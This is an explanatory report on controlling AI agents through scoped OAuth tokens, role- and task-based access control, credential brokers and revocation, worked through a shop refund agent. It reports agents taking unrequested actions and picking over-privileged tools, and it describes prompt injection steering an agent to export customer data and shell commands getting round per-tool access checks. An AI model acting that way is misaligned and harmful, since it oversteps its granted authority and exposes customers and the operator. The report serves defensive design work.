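# Scoped credentials, access control and action logs for AI agents, compared with inspecting their reasoning

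## What is an AI agent in a software system, and where are its actions decided?

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and the tools through which it acts. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) to a probability distribution over the next token. The model changes nothing in the world on its own. An agent can issue a refund or delete a file only because ordinary application code takes some of the model's output as a request and carries it out.

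An organisation can oversee an agent in two ways. It can treat the agent like any other program, by limiting its credentials, giving it a role and logging what it does. Or it can read the text in which the model works out what to do. How far the software controls can replace reading the model's reasoning depends on which decisions are made by code and which by the model, and this varies considerably between designs.

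For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes in the shop's chat window that a $34 mug arrived broken. The chat window files the message as a ticket and shows the customer whatever reply comes back.

### From the customer's message to the database and back

Engineers call the application code around the model the *harness*, but their definitions vary. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) includes the operational configuration as well as the software. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word only for the loop that calls the model, handles its requests and determines when to stop, and classes the instructions and tool descriptions as "scaffolding". The code matters most for control because, unlike a description, it can refuse a request.

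The mug's refund takes six steps:

1. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. `get_order` takes an order number; `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount.
2. The model returns a *tool call*, a structured request that names `get_order` and supplies the order number. Nothing has yet happened in the shop's systems.
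3. The harness reads the name and the argument and runs the matching function, which queries the order database. The database demands a credential, such as a secret key. The harness holds that key, and the model need never see it.
4. The harness appends the result (one mug, $34, delivered on Tuesday) to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model returns a second tool call: `issue_refund`, same order, $34. The harness passes the request to the payment service, which moves the money and writes a row in the refund table.
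6. The harness returns the confirmation. The model now produces a message for the customer and no tool call, and the harness takes that as the signal to stop.

The large providers document the same round trip. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* gives issuing a refund for a lost order as an example of a tool. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the harness behind OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

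Web search, web fetching and code execution work differently. Anthropic runs the code for these tools on its own servers, and the deployer's harness is usually notified of a call only after it has finished. The shop can't stop individual calls in that code, but it decided to allow them when it switched the tool on.

The final message to the customer is separate from the refund itself. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may report a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the mug refund, the outcome is the row in the refund table.

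### Permissions and the basic vocabulary

Access control, a field much older than language models, deals with whether the payment service should accept the request at step 5. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the field's terms to agents. A *principal* is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority someone can name, limit and record. *Authentication* establishes which principal is making a request. *Authorization* determines whether the rules allow that principal to take the requested action. An agent can pass authentication with a valid token and still have no authority to issue the refund it is requesting.

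A *credential* is what a principal presents to prove its identity or authority. The simplest is a static key, which anyone who holds it can use, so the payment service cannot distinguish the shop's agent from a thief with a copy. *Least privilege* is the rule that each principal should hold only the permissions its task requires. A *log* is a record of events that a system writes as they happen. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model produces while working out what to do, before or between its tool calls. *Prompt injection* occurs when the model follows text it reads, such as a customer's message, as if it were an instruction from its user.

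The shop's human support staff share one role with six permissions. A refund of up to $50 needs three of them.

| Permission in the support role | Needed for a refund of up to $50? |
|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes |
| Read orders | Yes |
| Issue refunds | Yes |
| Edit customer records | No |
| Send email | No |
| Export the customer list | No |

If the shop gives the agent the support role, it can refund mugs, but it can also export the customer list and email it to a stranger. If the agent instead holds only three permissions, none of which allows exports, and the systems behind the tools check them, an export request fails whatever the model's reason for making it. Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable rather than malicious, and conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision, never the decision itself. They also count reading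 as an action that needs authority.

### The refund agent as a fixed workflow

The shop can build this agent in two ways. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes systems in which predefined code paths direct the model and its tools from systems in which the model directs its own process. The first kind is a *fixed workflow*. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), its code may contain branches and retry loops, but the model does not choose the order of the steps and makes decisions only within the steps assigned to it.

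When the refund agent is built as a fixed workflow, code reads the ticket and fetches the order. It then asks the model whether the customer reports a damaged item. The model may answer yes, no or unclear. If the answer is yes and the order cost $50 or less, code refunds the order's price. If the answer is no, code sends a standard refusal. All other tickets go to a member of staff.

A reviewer can read the program and see that this agent can only refund the order's price, never above $50, send a standard refusal, or hand the case over. The reviewer can do this without predicting how the model will behave. A customer with an intact mug might trick the model into answering yes, and the shop would lose $34. But no trick can make the agent export the customer list, because no line of the program calls for that.

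The list stays short only if code also fixes the arguments. If the model fills in an argument such as the amount, injected text can alter it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) identifies this weakness in agents that commit to a list of tool calls in advance, even though injected text cannot add a call to that list. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. In its refund example, the tool `submit_refund()` takes no arguments, and the application supplies the order number.

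A system with its workflow in code may not offer such a list either. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), code determines the branches and tool use, and the model reasons within set steps. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) also puts the program in charge of execution, but lets the model use any tool, prompt or skill once the program reaches a given step. A reviewer of the second system could name many of the rules it enforces without knowing what might happen inside a step.

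### The same agent, directed by its model

In a *model-directed agent*, the model chooses the next step at run time. The harness supplies the ticket, the refund policy and the tools, then runs the six-step loop above for as long as the model keeps returning tool calls. The model might fetch the order and refund it at once, look through the customer's earlier tickets first, ask for a photograph, or refund half. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft specification for checking agents' actions, distinguishes agents, whose sequence of actions emerges from their reasoning, from conventional services, which carry out declared operations.

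Nobody can review those sequences one by one. If the agent has six tools, one for each permission in the support role, a run of just ten tool calls can take 6¹⁰ forms, a little over 60 million, not counting different arguments. But there are still only six operations, or three if the shop removes the tools that a refund does not need. A developer can put a check in the function behind each operation, such as one that rejects any refund above $50. So a reviewer can still list every operation a model-directed agent could perform, and permissions apply to individual operations.

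Testing an agent gives weaker assurance than using a fixed workflow, whose code rules out other paths altogether. Anthropic outlines a test for a refund agent that checks whether the agent verified identity, refunded at most $100 and gave a confirmation, and whether the shop's records show a processed refund. A pass shows only that the agent behaved well in the runs the testers tried.

Developers accept the loss because some tasks have no predictable order. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and model-directed agents for open-ended ones, though agents cost more and their errors can compound. The shop could handle refunds either way. Anthropic gives refund requests as an example of queries that code can route to their own process, but it also lists refunds among the actions in customer support, which it considers a natural fit for more open-ended agents.

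### When one tool can do almost anything

A list of operations is informative as long as each tool does one narrow thing. But coding agents depend on a command shell, the program people use to type instructions to an operating system, which runs whatever command it is given. The shell tool definition that Bolin prints has one required argument, the command to execute.

Suppose the shop adds such a tool so that its agent can search the courier's tracking files. The harness barely changes, since it now has four tools instead of three. But if the machine has network access and a stored database password, a single command can now query the customer table, save the result and post it to an outside address. A reviewer who reads every line of the harness still can't tell which commands the agent will run, because the relevant line runs whatever command arrives. Tools that control a desktop or a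 browser raise the same difficulty. If the browser is logged in to the shop's administration pages, the agent can click any button there.

An agent with a shell can also bypass the checks inside its narrow tools. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks applied to individual tools, not to the whole process. A file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds and did not measure how often attackers get past it. The refund agent would have the same fault, because a $50 limit inside `issue_refund` does not apply to a shell command that uses the same key to contact the payment service directly.

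A developer can confine the shell itself. Codex, for example, runs its shell in a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, so those servers must enforce their own limits. The servers can also change the tools they offer during a conversation, so a correct list of tools can go out of date without any edit to the harness. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

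For an agent with a shell, the useful inventory therefore lists the account its commands run under, the credentials those commands can reach and the network access they have.

### Two meanings of "acting within the model's reasoning"

An agent's actions are separate from its model's reasoning, and permissions apply only to the actions.

One is a tool call that the model chooses while reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 and how it compares with an average month. The model reasons, then calls a calculator and gets $7,500. It reasons about that result, then queries a database and gets a monthly average of $5,200. After reasoning again, it answers that revenue is 44% above average. The model chooses both actions in its reasoning but issues them as structured requests, which take effect only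 when the application runs them. If a developer forces the model to use a tool, and the model supports this, it makes the call without reasoning first.

The harness gets more detail about such an action than about the reasoning behind it. In the sequence that Bolin prints, the tool call includes its full command, while the reasoning next to it consists of a summary and an encrypted block. The harness also receives every request before running it, so it could check the request at that point, though many deployments lack such a check. Fernandez's claim that in current agents the decision and the execution are a single event, with no point of intervention between them, is therefore too strong for agents built on this loop.

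The other meaning is a judgement that never becomes a tool call. OpenAI notes that a model's response can contain no calls. Suppose the customer with the broken mug adds that a shard cut her son's hand, and that two friends had the same trouble. The agent refunds $34, replies politely and ignores the injury. Every permission check succeeds and the log shows a correct refund, but the shop never learns that it is selling a dangerous mug. A tighter credential would not have helped, because the agent requested no operation that a rule could block.

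A fixed workflow can fail in the same way. Its model answers yes to the question about damage, but the program has nowhere to record anything else the customer wrote. A reviewer can at least find this gap in the code before the agent handles any tickets, whereas a model-directed agent may report one injury and miss the next.

Developers can make some of these silent judgements visible. Anthropic advises that if a program has to search the model's prose for a decision, the decision should have been a tool call. The shop could require every ticket to end in a refund, a refusal or a handover, with a field for safety complaints. If the model ignored the injury, the field would be empty, and a supervisor could compare it with the ticket. But because the model fills in the field, it would be empty whether the model missed the sentence about the child's hand or read it and dismissed it. The reasoning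 trace might show which happened.

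## How does a scoped credential limit what an agent can do?

The refund agent's harness sends a credential with each request to the payment service. The service accepts or rejects the request based on its contents, the credential and the service's own records. It doesn't receive the customer's message or the model's reasoning, so the agent's power there depends on which operations the credential covers and how long it remains valid.

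A static API key is a long random string that the payment service accepts until someone replaces it. The main alternative is an access token under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to services. In OAuth's terms, the harness is the *client*, the program requesting access, and the payment service is the *resource server*. A separate *authorization server* determines what access the client gets and issues the token. A *scoped credential* is a token or key valid only for specified operations, at a specified service, for a specified time.

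OAuth does not specify a token format. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* standardises a common one, a digitally signed list of named values called *claims*. The table compares a typical static key with a token that the shop might issue to its agent.

| Field | Static API key | Token for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | Not in the key; the payment service recognises its own string | The shop's authorization server |
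| Subject (`sub`) | Not in the key; usually the shop's whole account | The refund agent |
| Client (`client_id`) | Not in the key; every program with a copy looks the same | The refund agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | Not in the key; any service that accepts the string | The payment service |
| Scope (`scope`) | Whatever the service allows that account to do | Creating refunds |
| Expiry (`exp`) | None | Five minutes after issue |

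A service can narrow a static key by storing limits for it in its own database. But Surapani and colleagues find that static keys generally have coarse scope, covering an endpoint or an account, and are revoked manually and irregularly.

### A token from issue to expiry

Here is the refund token written out, with short names where a real one would usually have web addresses:

```
Header
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-7" }

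Claims
{
  "iss": "shop-auth",
  "sub": "refund-agent",
  "client_id": "refund-agent",
  "aud": "shop-payments",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "jti": "b7e1c4"
}
```

The header gives the type of token, the signing method and the key to check it with. `iat` is the time of issue in seconds since 1970, here noon UTC on 7 October 2026. `exp`, the expiry time, is 300 seconds later, and `jti` is a unique identifier for this token. The subject and the client are the same here because the agent acts in its own name. If a person has granted the access, the subject should be that person.

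1. The harness authenticates to the authorization server and asks for a token for the payment service with the scope `refunds.create`.
2. The authorization server checks that the shop's policy allows this client that scope. It fills in the claims and signs them with its private key.
3. The harness keeps the token. When the model returns the `issue_refund` call, the harness sends the payment service the order number, the amount and the token.
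4. The payment service checks the token's type, issuer and signature, looks for its own name in the audience, and confirms that the expiry time has not passed. If any of these checks fails, it answers with the error `invalid_token`.
5. The service compares the scope with the requested operation. Bertocci leaves the details of this step to each service.
6. At 12:05 the token expires, and the harness has to request another. Services may allow some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes, which for a token this short is a large extension.

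Suppose injected text in a ticket leads the model to request the customer list. If the harness sends the request to the customer database with this token, the database refuses it because the token's audience is the payment service. If the agent asks the payment service to change the shop's bank account, the audience matches, but the service refuses because the token's scope doesn't cover that change. If a thief finds the token in an old log file, it will have expired. Editing the token doesn't get around these limits, because any change to the claims invalidates the signature.

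These protections depend on the authorization server's signing keys staying secure. Bertocci warns that an attacker who obtains any one of the server's published signing keys can produce tokens that services will accept. The protections also depend on the shop choosing a short token lifetime. The standard requires an expiry time but sets no maximum, and the two timestamps in its sample token are about 245 days apart.

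Even the five-minute token is broader than the shop's policy. Until 12:05, it allows any number of refunds, of any amount, on any order. The token doesn't include the $50 limit, so the payment service or the harness has to apply it separately.

### Putting the amount and the recipient in the token

A scope is a short label, which suits a request such as reading a user's profile. It does not suit a request to transfer €45 to a particular merchant. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details` for cases like this. It holds structured objects, and the one for the broken mug could look like this:

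```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "locations": ["shop-payments"],
  "identifier": "order-1042",
  "maximum": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "34.00" }
}]
```

The authorization server puts the object inside the signed token, so the payment service can refuse a refund of $340 or a refund on order 1043. The recipient is implicit here because the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. In the standard's bank transfer example, the object includes the amount, €123.50, and the creditor's name and account number.

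The authorization server must reject any unknown object type and any field that the type does not define. But the fields have no universal meaning. The shop invented `maximum`, which limits nothing unless the payment service's code compares it with the requested amount. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to tell which of two arbitrary requests is for more access. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in some services but not in others. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard also gives services no way to describe their object types to clients, which must therefore rely on private agreements. His proposed remedy is an individual draft and not yet a standard.

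Developers can also grant more than they intended, because an object grants every combination of the actions and data types it lists. In the standard's example, an object that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects. If the shop put orders and refunds in a single object with the actions "read" and "create", its agent might be able to create orders.

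Preventing repeated actions requires a separate rule, because the standard's common fields cover location, action, data type, identifier and level of privilege, but not the number of uses. To stop the agent from refunding the same $34 five times, the payment service must keep its own record of what it has already refunded.

The authorization server should take the $34 figure from the order database, because injected text can alter any amount the model supplies. Working out a task's permissions is harder when no such record exists, which is a problem of role design.

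### Tokens that work only with a key

Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which anyone holding a copy can use. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a way to make a copied token useless on its own.

The harness first generates a private and public key pair. When it requests a token, it attaches a proof signed with the private key. The authorization server then writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token, in a claim called `cnf`. For every later request, the harness signs a new proof covering the request's type, address and time, a unique identifier, and a hash of the token. The payment service checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token lacks the private key needed to sign the proof.

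This also helps if one of the shop's own services is malicious and tries to use the tokens it receives at another service. Audience claims can prevent the same attack, but Fett and colleagues report that many deployments have found audience restriction too cumbersome to use. So the audience field in the refund token is harder to maintain across many services than the example suggests.

The method also has gaps. The proof covers the request's address but not its body, which would normally contain the refund amount, so the connection's encryption has to protect the amount from alteration. A service that hasn't implemented the method would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. An intruder could also prepare proofs with future timestamps and take them away to use later, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value it recently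 supplied.

For agents, the method's most important limit is that it does not protect against malicious code running inside the client. Fett and colleagues say it cannot stop malicious scripts in a web page, which can use the page's signing key even if they cannot copy it. An agent with a command shell is in much the same position if its commands can reach the key. Storage that allows signing but not copying would keep the key on the machine, but a command written under the influence of injected text could still ask for a signature and send a valid request.

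### Issuing access for one task

Operators often can't tell in advance which tools an agent will need, so they give it broad credentials that are always valid. *Just-in-time* issue instead grants authority only when a particular action needs it. The refund agent would start each ticket without a refund token. After fetching the order, the harness would request a token covering that order and amount. If the agent issues 20 refunds a day and each token lasts five minutes, its refund tokens are valid for at most 100 minutes a day, plus any leeway, compared with 1,440 minutes for a static key.

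A short-lived token limits the damage if a thief copies it, but helps little if an intruder controls the harness, because the harness can always request another. The authorization server therefore has to evaluate each request. Surapani and colleagues argue that it should check who delegated the task, whether the proposed operation and its arguments fit the task, and whether there is enough evidence to reconstruct the decision later. A server that issues a refund token to any client claiming to be the refund agent adds complexity but little protection over a static key.

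The harness must prove its identity before it holds any credential. If the shop stores a password for the authorization server in the harness's configuration, it again has a static secret, which can be used to obtain every other credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox and address it by separating the credential that identifies the running program from the authority to act.

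The identifying credential can come from the platform that runs the harness. A cloud platform has a record of which program it started on which machine, and it can issue the program a short-lived signed statement of this, called a *workload identity*. The harness presents the statement to the authorization server, which decides whether to issue a refund token. The payment service should not accept the statement in place of a token, so that proof of identity does not by itself grant access. Workload identities work best on infrastructure that the shop or its provider controls. Surapani and colleagues list proving identity outside such infrastructure as an open problem. This would include identifying an agent on an employee's laptop.

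A workload identity also identifies only the program, not which customer or employee the program is working for. Systems can carry that information through delegation, by exchanging one token for a narrower one at each handover.

### Taking access back

A shop may need to withdraw a token before it expires. Surapani and colleagues list reasons including the end of the task, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls and a detected prompt injection. They also list changes to the agent itself, such as a new model, a new prompt or a removed tool.

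*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes a standard procedure for revoking a token, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. The client sends the token to a revocation address, and the authorization server invalidates it. The server can also invalidate tokens on its own when it detects a threat, which matters if the client itself has gone wrong.

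However, the payment service can check the refund token without contacting the authorization server. If the shop revokes the token at 12:01, the token itself doesn't change, so the payment service will accept it until 12:05 or a little later. The token could instead be a meaningless reference number that the service must look up at the authorization server on every request. Revocation would then take effect at the next lookup, but each request would need an extra message, and the payment service would depend on the authorization server being available.

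Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as a compromise. The client holds a second, longer-lived credential called a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token stops the client from getting new access tokens, and its last one soon expires. For this reason, the standard requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. The refresh token needs at least as much protection as a static key would, since anyone able to use it can keep getting new access tokens.

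In an emergency, the shop might need to revoke dozens of tokens for one user across several applications. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security tool could send to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. This is another individual draft. The request revokes tokens by user, so the shop would have to establish which user its agents' tokens belong to before relying on it.

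### How often access outlasts the work

There is little evidence on how organisations remove AI tools' access, and most of it comes from companies that sell a remedy. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a 2026 survey by Delinea, an identity-security vendor. In it, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoked permissions on a schedule or left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. In the same survey, 99.7% of the leaders said they had a formal policy on which data AI tools could access.

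The article gives no sample size, and the question was about controls. An organisation without automatic removal might still use tokens that expire in an hour, or have an administrator who promptly removes access by hand. The 42% therefore does not show how often an agent's access outlasted its task, and the article's title is stronger than the figure supports. The figure does suggest that many organisations depend on someone remembering to remove access.

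Business teams and employees sometimes connect AI tools without approval from IT, according to Help Net Security. Surapani and colleagues call the result a *shadow agent*, which can use tools but appears in no register, and often uses a shared key or an employee's own login. They warn that heavy approval procedures encourage the practice, and recommend making registration easier than bypassing it.

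Revoking the credential may also leave the agent running. Some organisations in the survey could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the session, so the agent might keep working with whatever it could still reach. If the refund agent had already downloaded 200 orders, revoking its token would not remove them from its working files.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

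The harness can keep the secret from the model only while the agent has narrow tools. Programs commonly store credentials in environment variables or files. If the agent has a command shell that runs in the same environment as the harness, it can print those credentials into the model's context with a single command.

A *credential broker* removes the secret from that environment. It is a separate program that adds the credential to requests after they leave the agent. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, documents one for its agent sandboxes. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy on the host machine, outside the sandbox, that intercepts the agent's outgoing web requests. The proxy looks up the matching credential on the host, overwrites the authentication header and forwards the request. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the sandbox's configuration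 specifies which requests to match and which header to write, while the user supplies the secret on the host. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.

Most of these requests are encrypted, so an intermediary cannot normally alter them. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation for a similar product, explains the usual solution. The proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection itself, using a certificate the sandbox trusts, and then adds the header. The proxy can therefore read everything the agent sends to those services, and an attacker who took over the proxy would get both the traffic and the secrets.

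Several other companies use the approach. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, a vendor's article, lists Anthropic and Vercel among them and reports that Anthropic's managed agents keep credentials even from the harness. NVIDIA claims that in its OpenShell system, a prompt injection that exposed the environment variables would not reveal a usable key for the language model service. This claim covers only traffic to the model, not every credential an agent might use.

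A broker keeps the real credential out of the agent's environment, which contains only the placeholder `proxy-managed`. This prevents theft of the credential even if the agent posts its whole environment on a public forum. The agent can still misuse its access, because the broker attaches the credential to any request that matches its rules, including one caused by a prompt injection. If the credential allows exports of the customer list, the agent can export the list without ever seeing the credential.

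Configuration can weaken the design further. Docker's sandboxes have a passthrough option that sends the real token into the sandbox, which Docker says reduces isolation. According to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, secrets for services are global by default, so every sandbox the user creates later can use them. An unrelated coding agent on the same machine could then also use a secret that the shop stored for its refund agent.

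A broker and a narrow token protect against different failures, as the refund example shows. The table assumes that the agent's commands can read any credential that is not behind a broker, and that a thief who copies a token does not also have its signing key.

| Credential | A thief uses a copy | A tricked agent exports the customer list | A tricked agent refunds an intact $34 mug |
|---|---|---|---|
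| Static key with all support permissions | Works until someone replaces the key | Works | Works |
| Five-minute refund token | Works for refunds until expiry | Refused | Works |
| Five-minute refund token with proof of possession | Refused | Refused | Works |
| Static key with all support permissions, behind a broker | No copy in the sandbox to steal | Works | Works |
| Five-minute refund token, behind a broker | No copy in the sandbox to steal | Refused | Works |

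### What a scope cannot express

The last column is the same in every row because refunding an intact mug and refunding a broken one are the same operation. Both requests contain an order number and the amount, $34. The agent needs permission to refund broken mugs, and that permission also lets it refund intact ones.

Surapani and colleagues give `files.read` as an example of a scope that doesn't specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant, who may receive their contents, how many times the agent may read them, or that access expires when the work ends. Structured authorization details can specify some of these limits. For example, if an agent followed injected instructions to go through the order numbers one by one and copy out the addresses, a token for reading only order 1042 would keep it from reading the other orders.

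But some legitimate tasks need wide access. Suppose a manager asks the agent whether other customers have received broken mugs. The agent has to read hundreds of orders, so the shop can't restrict it to one. The credential allows each lookup, whether the agent is counting damaged mugs or assembling a list of wealthy customers. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting what an agent can accumulate through permitted lookups as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

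They also say that the field lacks a widely adopted vocabulary for stating a task's purpose in a form that services can enforce. Such a vocabulary would make stated purposes more consistent, but it would not make them true. The shop could add a field `"reason": "damaged"` to every refund request, and the payment service could reject requests without it. But if the model fills in the field, an agent that a customer has deceived will still enter "damaged".

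The shop can have a service check part of a refund's purpose against facts it can look up. The payment service could require a ticket number and confirm that the ticket is open, that it concerns this order and that nobody has already refunded the order. Those records don't show whether the mug is broken, so the shop still relies on the customer's message and the model's judgement of it.

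## Can the roles used for employees govern an agent?

Most large organisations already control what employees may do through *role-based access control* (RBAC), which assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, an archived page from the US standards institute NIST, dates the formal model to 1992 and cites an estimate that most users in enterprises of 500 or more were using it by 2010. The shop's six-permission support role is an ordinary example, and giving it to the refund agent would take a few minutes.

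### How a role decides a request

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out the model in a proposal that preceded the American standard of 2004. A role is a job function within an organisation. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on an object, such as creating a refund. Two relations connect users, roles and permissions:

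- *User assignment* (UA) is a set of pairs, each containing a user and a role.
- *Permission assignment* (PA) is a set of pairs, each containing a permission and a role.

Both are many-to-many, so a user can hold several roles and several roles can include the same permission. A user works in a *session*, in which they activate some or all of their roles. The system allows a request if at least one active role has the permission:

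```
allow(session, operation, object)  ⇔
    there is a role r active in the session
    such that ((operation, object), r) is in PA
```

If the shop gives its agent the support role, UA contains the pair (refund agent, support). PA contains six pairs for that role, including ((export, customer list), support), so the agent can export the customer list while working on any ticket.

Ferraiolo and colleagues limit the word "user" to people for simplicity, but note that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents". Extending it this way would not change the rule.

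The model also has rules to prevent conflicts of interest. An administrator names a set of roles and a number *n*. Under *static separation of duty*, no user may hold *n* or more of those roles. Under *dynamic separation of duty*, a user may hold them all but may not activate *n* or more at once. For example, a cashier who is also a supervisor would have to close the cash drawer before acting as supervisor.

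### Rules based on attributes and relationships

*Attribute-based access control* (ABAC), as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies, evaluates facts about the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the circumstances. The shop could allow a refund only if the amount is at most $50 and the parcel arrived in the last 30 days. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji and Wu (2026) build such rules into a monitor for agents' tool calls.

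*Relationship-based access control* decides access by the links between people and things. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes its best-known implementation, a system at Google. According to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, the basic check is whether user U is related to object O via relation R. The shop could let the agent read order 1042 only while it is handling a ticket linked to that order. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies the idea to agents that pass on part of their authority, so that limits follow the links between those agents.

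Both methods can express limits that a plain role cannot, but the shop must keep more facts accurate and work out how its rules interact. NIST describes attribute-based control as easy to set up but complex to manage.

### The case for roles

Administrators are familiar with roles, and most business software supports them. An auditor can list who holds the support role and compare the role's permissions with what the job requires. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends roles for agents partly because each role's permissions have been approved in advance and can be audited.

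Some products make this audit difficult. The 2001 proposal requires a way to list the users in a role but makes listing a role's permissions optional, because many well-accepted systems could not do it.

The rule above is also deterministic, so the same session, operation, object and tables always give the same answer. An injected instruction, however persuasive, cannot add a pair to PA unless the agent has permission to administer roles.

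### Permissions that stand open

A role includes every permission its holder may need over months of work, but an agent needs only a few of them for a few minutes to handle a ticket. The table shows this difference as the same agent handles different tickets, comparing the six-permission support role with a refund role that has only the three permissions identified earlier.

| Ticket | Permissions needed | Unused in the support role | Unused in the refund role |
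|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | Read tickets, read orders | 4 | 1 |
| "My $34 mug arrived broken" | Read tickets, read orders, issue refunds | 3 | 0 |
| "Please correct my address" | Read tickets, edit customer records | 4 | Agent can't do the task |

The refund role gives the agent exactly the permissions it needs for the broken mug. But it also lets the agent issue refunds while answering a question about a parcel, and it doesn't let the agent change an address. If the shop adds that permission to the role, the agent will have it on every other ticket too.

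Organisations widely tolerate such gaps. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. An employee's excess permissions may do little harm for years, since a support worker rarely tries to export the customer list just because the system allows it. There is less reason to expect the same restraint from agents. The paper also cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time.

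This can cause trouble even without an attacker. For example, an agent issuing a refund might also correct the customer's address without being asked, and the support role would allow it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Among the 39 works he reviewed, he found no access-control paper that addressed the problem.

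*Task-based access control* attaches permissions to the task. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines the authorization for a task *t* as a set of pairs:

```
Π(t) = { (tool, operation) : t needs the tool,
                             and needs that operation on it }
```

The agent gets this set of permissions when the task starts and loses it when the task ends. This definition assumes that somebody already knows what each task needs. For employees, an administrator would have to review every assignment. An agent's assignment usually arrives as text, so software can try to predict the permissions from it.

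### Noyan's test of roles against tasks

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from two papers by Halil Burak Noyan, an independent researcher. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a system with three layers, and an agent gets a permission only if all three allow it:

1. A *role ceiling* lists the most that an agent in a given department may ever hold.
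2. A *task classifier*, separate from the agent, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
3. A set of prohibitions removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests.

To test this, Noyan needed tasks with known permissions. He invented a software company, TechCorp, with six departments, and had a language model write 600 requests that its employees might make. In a second call, a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Separating the two steps kept the requests from being written to suit the labels.

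The first run also tested the roles, which Noyan had derived from the company's policy. In 46 cases, a plausible request needed a permission that its department lacked. He then made three changes that widened the roles, for example by letting engineers' agents read email, and two that clarified the policy. Violations fell to three. Roles written from a policy document can therefore be too narrow for the work as well as too broad for each task, and the usual fix is to widen them.

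Noyan (2026) reports the evaluation in the second paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. He trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The model outputs a confidence score for each permission, and the system grants the permission if the score passes a threshold. Noyan sorted the permissions into three risk tiers and required more confidence for the riskier ones. He recommends thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, from the riskiest tier to the least risky.

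The evaluation also uses the tiers to measure an agent's exposure. Each permission adds 3 points if it is in the riskiest tier, 2 if it is in the middle tier and 1 if it is in the lowest. The tiers contain four, eight and three permissions respectively, so an agent with all of them has an exposure of 4×3 + 8×2 + 3×1 = 31.

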